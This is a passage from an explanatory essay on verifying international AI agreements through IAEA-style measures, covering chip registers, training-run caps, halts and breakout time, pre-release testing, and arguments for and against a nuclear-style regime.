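Negotiators would also have to define ownership. A cap on each company's holdings would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly use other companies' chips. A cap on each country's holdings would have to specify which country's total includes chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia.

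### A cap on the size of training runs

Inspectors can use a site's hardware inventory to calculate the most computing it could do. They could rule out a 90-day run totaling 10^24 operations at any isolated site with fewer than about 320 H100s, but almost every site they worry about has more.

A higher limit would make the register much more useful. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 320,000 H100s running for 90 days, and the world's roughly 45 million H100-equivalents could fill at most 140 sites of that size. Inspectors could concentrate on those sites, as long as smaller ones were not working together. However, a limit high enough to verify with an inventory would leave most current AI development untouched. A limit of 10^27 would permit runs about 170 times as large as the one that produced Kimi K2.5.

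With a lower limit, inspectors have to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if a rule restricts only model development, the verifier can reduce this work by skipping detailed checks on chips that do something else. Cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads under supervision, or operators could lock some chips into groups with connections too slow for training.

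If the example data center locked 80% of its 132,000 chips into such groups, inspectors would have 26,400 left to check in detail. That would save a lot of labor, but in principle the remaining chips could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about 26 hours.

Because unexplained chip-hours can have innocent causes, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first asking for clarification, then checking the facility or organization more intensively. It notes that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions useful for settling ambiguities.

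Existing laws offer no model for using hardware declarations to verify AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### A halt to frontier training

A complete halt would be stricter than a cap, but parts of it would be easier to verify. If a site is banned from all training, inspectors do not have to measure the size of a run, because any training is a violation. If the chips are supposed to be off, inspectors do not even have to distinguish training from inference.

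Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a less drastic check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that a chip is busy, without revealing what it is computing.

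Governments are unlikely to switch off all AI chips, because the same chips run services that people use. If inference and smaller training runs are allowed, most of the difficulties of a training cap return. The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore require chips to be off whenever inspectors cannot establish that their use is permitted, so uncertainty would count against the operator. The IAEA has no such power over a reprocessing plant, which can keep running even if its annual plutonium balance is uncertain by 80 kg.

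A halt would also be easy to reverse. In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to achieve what an agreement forbids after deciding to break the agreement. At 40% utilization, a site with 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. A one-year breakout time for a run of 10^26 operations would require limiting a state to about 7,900 working H100s.

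Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They estimate that if countries dismantled their existing chips and the industry that makes them, breakout might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because they think monitoring can work and the chips have valuable permitted uses.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, would rely much more on people. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, code, work logs and data on chip use. They could question staff and direct AI agents to search the records. Governments would use chipmakers' production and sales records mainly to rule out large hidden projects.

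This could work well inside the companies, because a large training run involves many people and leaves many records. A state that wanted to cheat would put its secret project somewhere else, and finding it would still depend on chip counts, satellite images and informants. The commentary also argues that inspections would give away few company secrets, since states can already steal them easily. That is plausible for research ideas but less so for the weights of the best closed models, since no theft of those weights has been publicly confirmed.

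### Safety tests before release

If a testing rule only requires companies to run certain tests, the verifier can examine the records and repeat some of the tests. A secret data center elsewhere would not matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this a positive rule because it requires some work to happen. If the rule also bans large-scale use of untested models, the verifier has to account for all the chips that could be running one.

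When a company starts selling access to a new model, the release is easy to notice, and anyone can ask whether a test result is on file. It is much harder to find out that a company is using an untested model for its own research, or that an army is using one. Hardware data could show that either has enough chips to run a model on a large scale, but not which model it is running.

A national chip register would contribute almost nothing to verifying the "release gate regulation" that Belfield proposes. Under this proposal, independent testers would examine a model, and regulators could eventually refuse to let a company release it. The testers would need access to the model, and perhaps to its weights. Inspectors would then have to confirm that customers were getting the version that passed, for instance by comparing fingerprints and re-running a sample of answers.

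Even perfect verification would show only that the model had passed the agreed tests, which might still miss the danger.

### Limits on who may hold a model

A register of chips can show which declared sites have enough memory to run a model, but not who has a copy of it. A search for large data centers would miss anyone running the model on a few servers.

Governments could restrict the hardware instead. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic AI regulation. A state without certification could still obtain a stolen or published model, but would struggle to run it for a whole country or train a better one. Hardware declarations could verify this rule about as well as they could verify an ownership cap, because inspectors would again be looking for chips that their holders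 are not allowed to have.

### What other IAEA tools could contribute

Inventories are only part of the IAEA's work. Krawec judges the AI counterparts of 24 IAEA tools on technical, institutional, political and time-related feasibility. The results vary widely, as three of these counterparts show.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source information system | A shared database of news, research papers, company announcements and hardware shipments | High | Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
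| Voluntary reporting scheme | Extra disclosures by AI companies, such as compute summaries and outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish some of this, but would have to agree to more |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data center | Low | No authority exists that could demand it |

Inventories have a low rating mainly because the United States and China have not created an agency with the necessary powers. The rating does not mean that chips are hard to count.

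The high rating is a poor guide to how much the database would prove. The IAEA's own system automatically collects new items twice a day, and analysts may spend five minutes to an hour a day on it, confirming or discarding them. The system is valuable because the agency can compare a news report or a scientific paper with what the state has declared and what inspectors have found. An AI database would have few official declarations to compare with. It could still help researchers find large data centers and notice new models, as Epoch AI's maps already do, but it would not reveal how many operations went into a training run.

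Voluntary reports have a similar limitation. AI companies have published system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, since 2019, but a company that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of these reports.

### Arguments for a nuclear-style system

Belfield makes the most direct case for copying nuclear institutions. He proposes combining an international agency that checks each country's AI regulation with a chip agreement modeled on the NPT. He argues mainly that the AI supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

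The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. In 2024 Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10^29 operations and use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. A project of that size would be hard to hide. He concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites made such large projects unnecessary. His plan also lets the compute threshold rise over time so that it covers only the largest models, and older frontier models would gradually fall below it.

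Baker's more cautious 2023 study concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. Secrecy was one such problem, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive as the location of a data center. The study considers only training on very large numbers of specialized chips with built-in verification mechanisms.

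This conclusion depends on engineers developing secure, private and affordable ways to check what chips do. It also depends on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

More than three years later, the first preparation is far from complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, were also the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough. On that estimate, a program started now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Baker's historical argument is convincing about the politics, but it cannot show that the engineering will succeed.

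The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather chips in declared sites, where inspectors could watch them without waiting for that technology. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals and find that seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on how chips are used, but only this draft requires owners to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities.

Consolidation makes the draft agreement strong for declared chips, so the main risk is undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 H100s easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably easy too. They say it is unclear how easily sites with 1,000 could be found, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Reaching their training limit in 90 days would take about 320 H100s, which is between those last two sizes.

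Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden hardware is the first part of such a system to fail. They add that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. The early months would therefore matter most, and the draft gives countries just 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters.

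### Arguments against it

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, argue that nuclear safeguards work because bombs require special materials with unique, measurable signatures. AI is mostly software with uses throughout society, so they conclude that methods like the IAEA's would "not work for AI". They prefer staged releases with audits and risk assessments, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration handles medicines, and an international scientific body like the one on climate change.

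The comment's argument is strong against limits on who may hold a model. It is much weaker against a cap on chip ownership, because inspectors can count chips but not copies of software. The comment mentions that training can require supercomputers but does not discuss whether governments could track them.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject chips as a counterpart to uranium and plutonium. They argue that smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, the few dominant suppliers will eventually face competitors, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware.

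The smuggling is weak evidence about how a system with inspections would work, because no inspector had the right to check the buyers' stock. The point about algorithms is harder to answer, because it applies with or without inspections.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is too widely useful for nuclear-style controls, and that its strategic value increases gradually. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI model usually brings a slight advantage. They present this gradual increase as a reason to reject the nuclear model, but it also makes some hardware agreements easier to verify, because inspectors do not have to find every hidden chip if a few thousand bring only a small advantage.

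In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) points to an earlier obstacle. Stewart argues that governments built nuclear safeguards because they agreed on the threat, but that as of 2023 nobody had established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, the article also cites the dominance of private companies and the intangible nature of AI.

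According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government in July 2026 to support international tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. This is still far from agreement between Washington and Beijing on the threat.

Evidence from other treaties supports Stewart's emphasis on politics. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The US-Soviet treaty START I scored 58.69, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, even though biological weapons are also dangerous. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but a gap this wide would probably remain with different weights.

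Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to companies and their models. But their results leave room for more optimism about an agreement between two countries. They gave their highest scores to treaties between the United States and Moscow, which had similar power and similar reasons to demand inspections. The United States and China might eventually be in that position over AI.

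More recently, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no equivalent way to measure what an AI system can do. An IAEA for AI might therefore copy the "institutional form without its epistemic foundation". This is a serious problem for any rule about capabilities, including required safety tests, but not for a cap on chips, which inspectors can count much as they count centrifuges.

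### Facts and different agreements

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Belfield expects frontier AI to remain dependent on huge data centers, while Horowitz and Kahn doubt that expensive chips will remain a bottleneck. Both could be right for a while, because the largest training runs can keep growing even as older capabilities become cheap. Evidence will also show how quickly China can build its own chip industry and whether monitoring devices can withstand tampering by a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends pilot programs and attempts to defeat the devices, which could answer the last question before any treaty relied on the devices.

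The writers disagree on other points because they have different agreements in mind. Baker and Belfield mainly want to oversee a few very large training runs. Afina and Lewis are more concerned with harms from AI products already in use, and the staged releases they favor would need little information about hardware. One could accept their plan for products and still want a register of large data centers.

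The sharpest disagreement is over how much cheating an agreement could survive. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they cannot accept even one successful secret project. Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence unproven and expect the benefits of AI to grow gradually. If they are right, an agreement might be useful even with a chip count that was off by 3%, whereas a few hundred hidden chips could be too many if Scher and colleagues are right.
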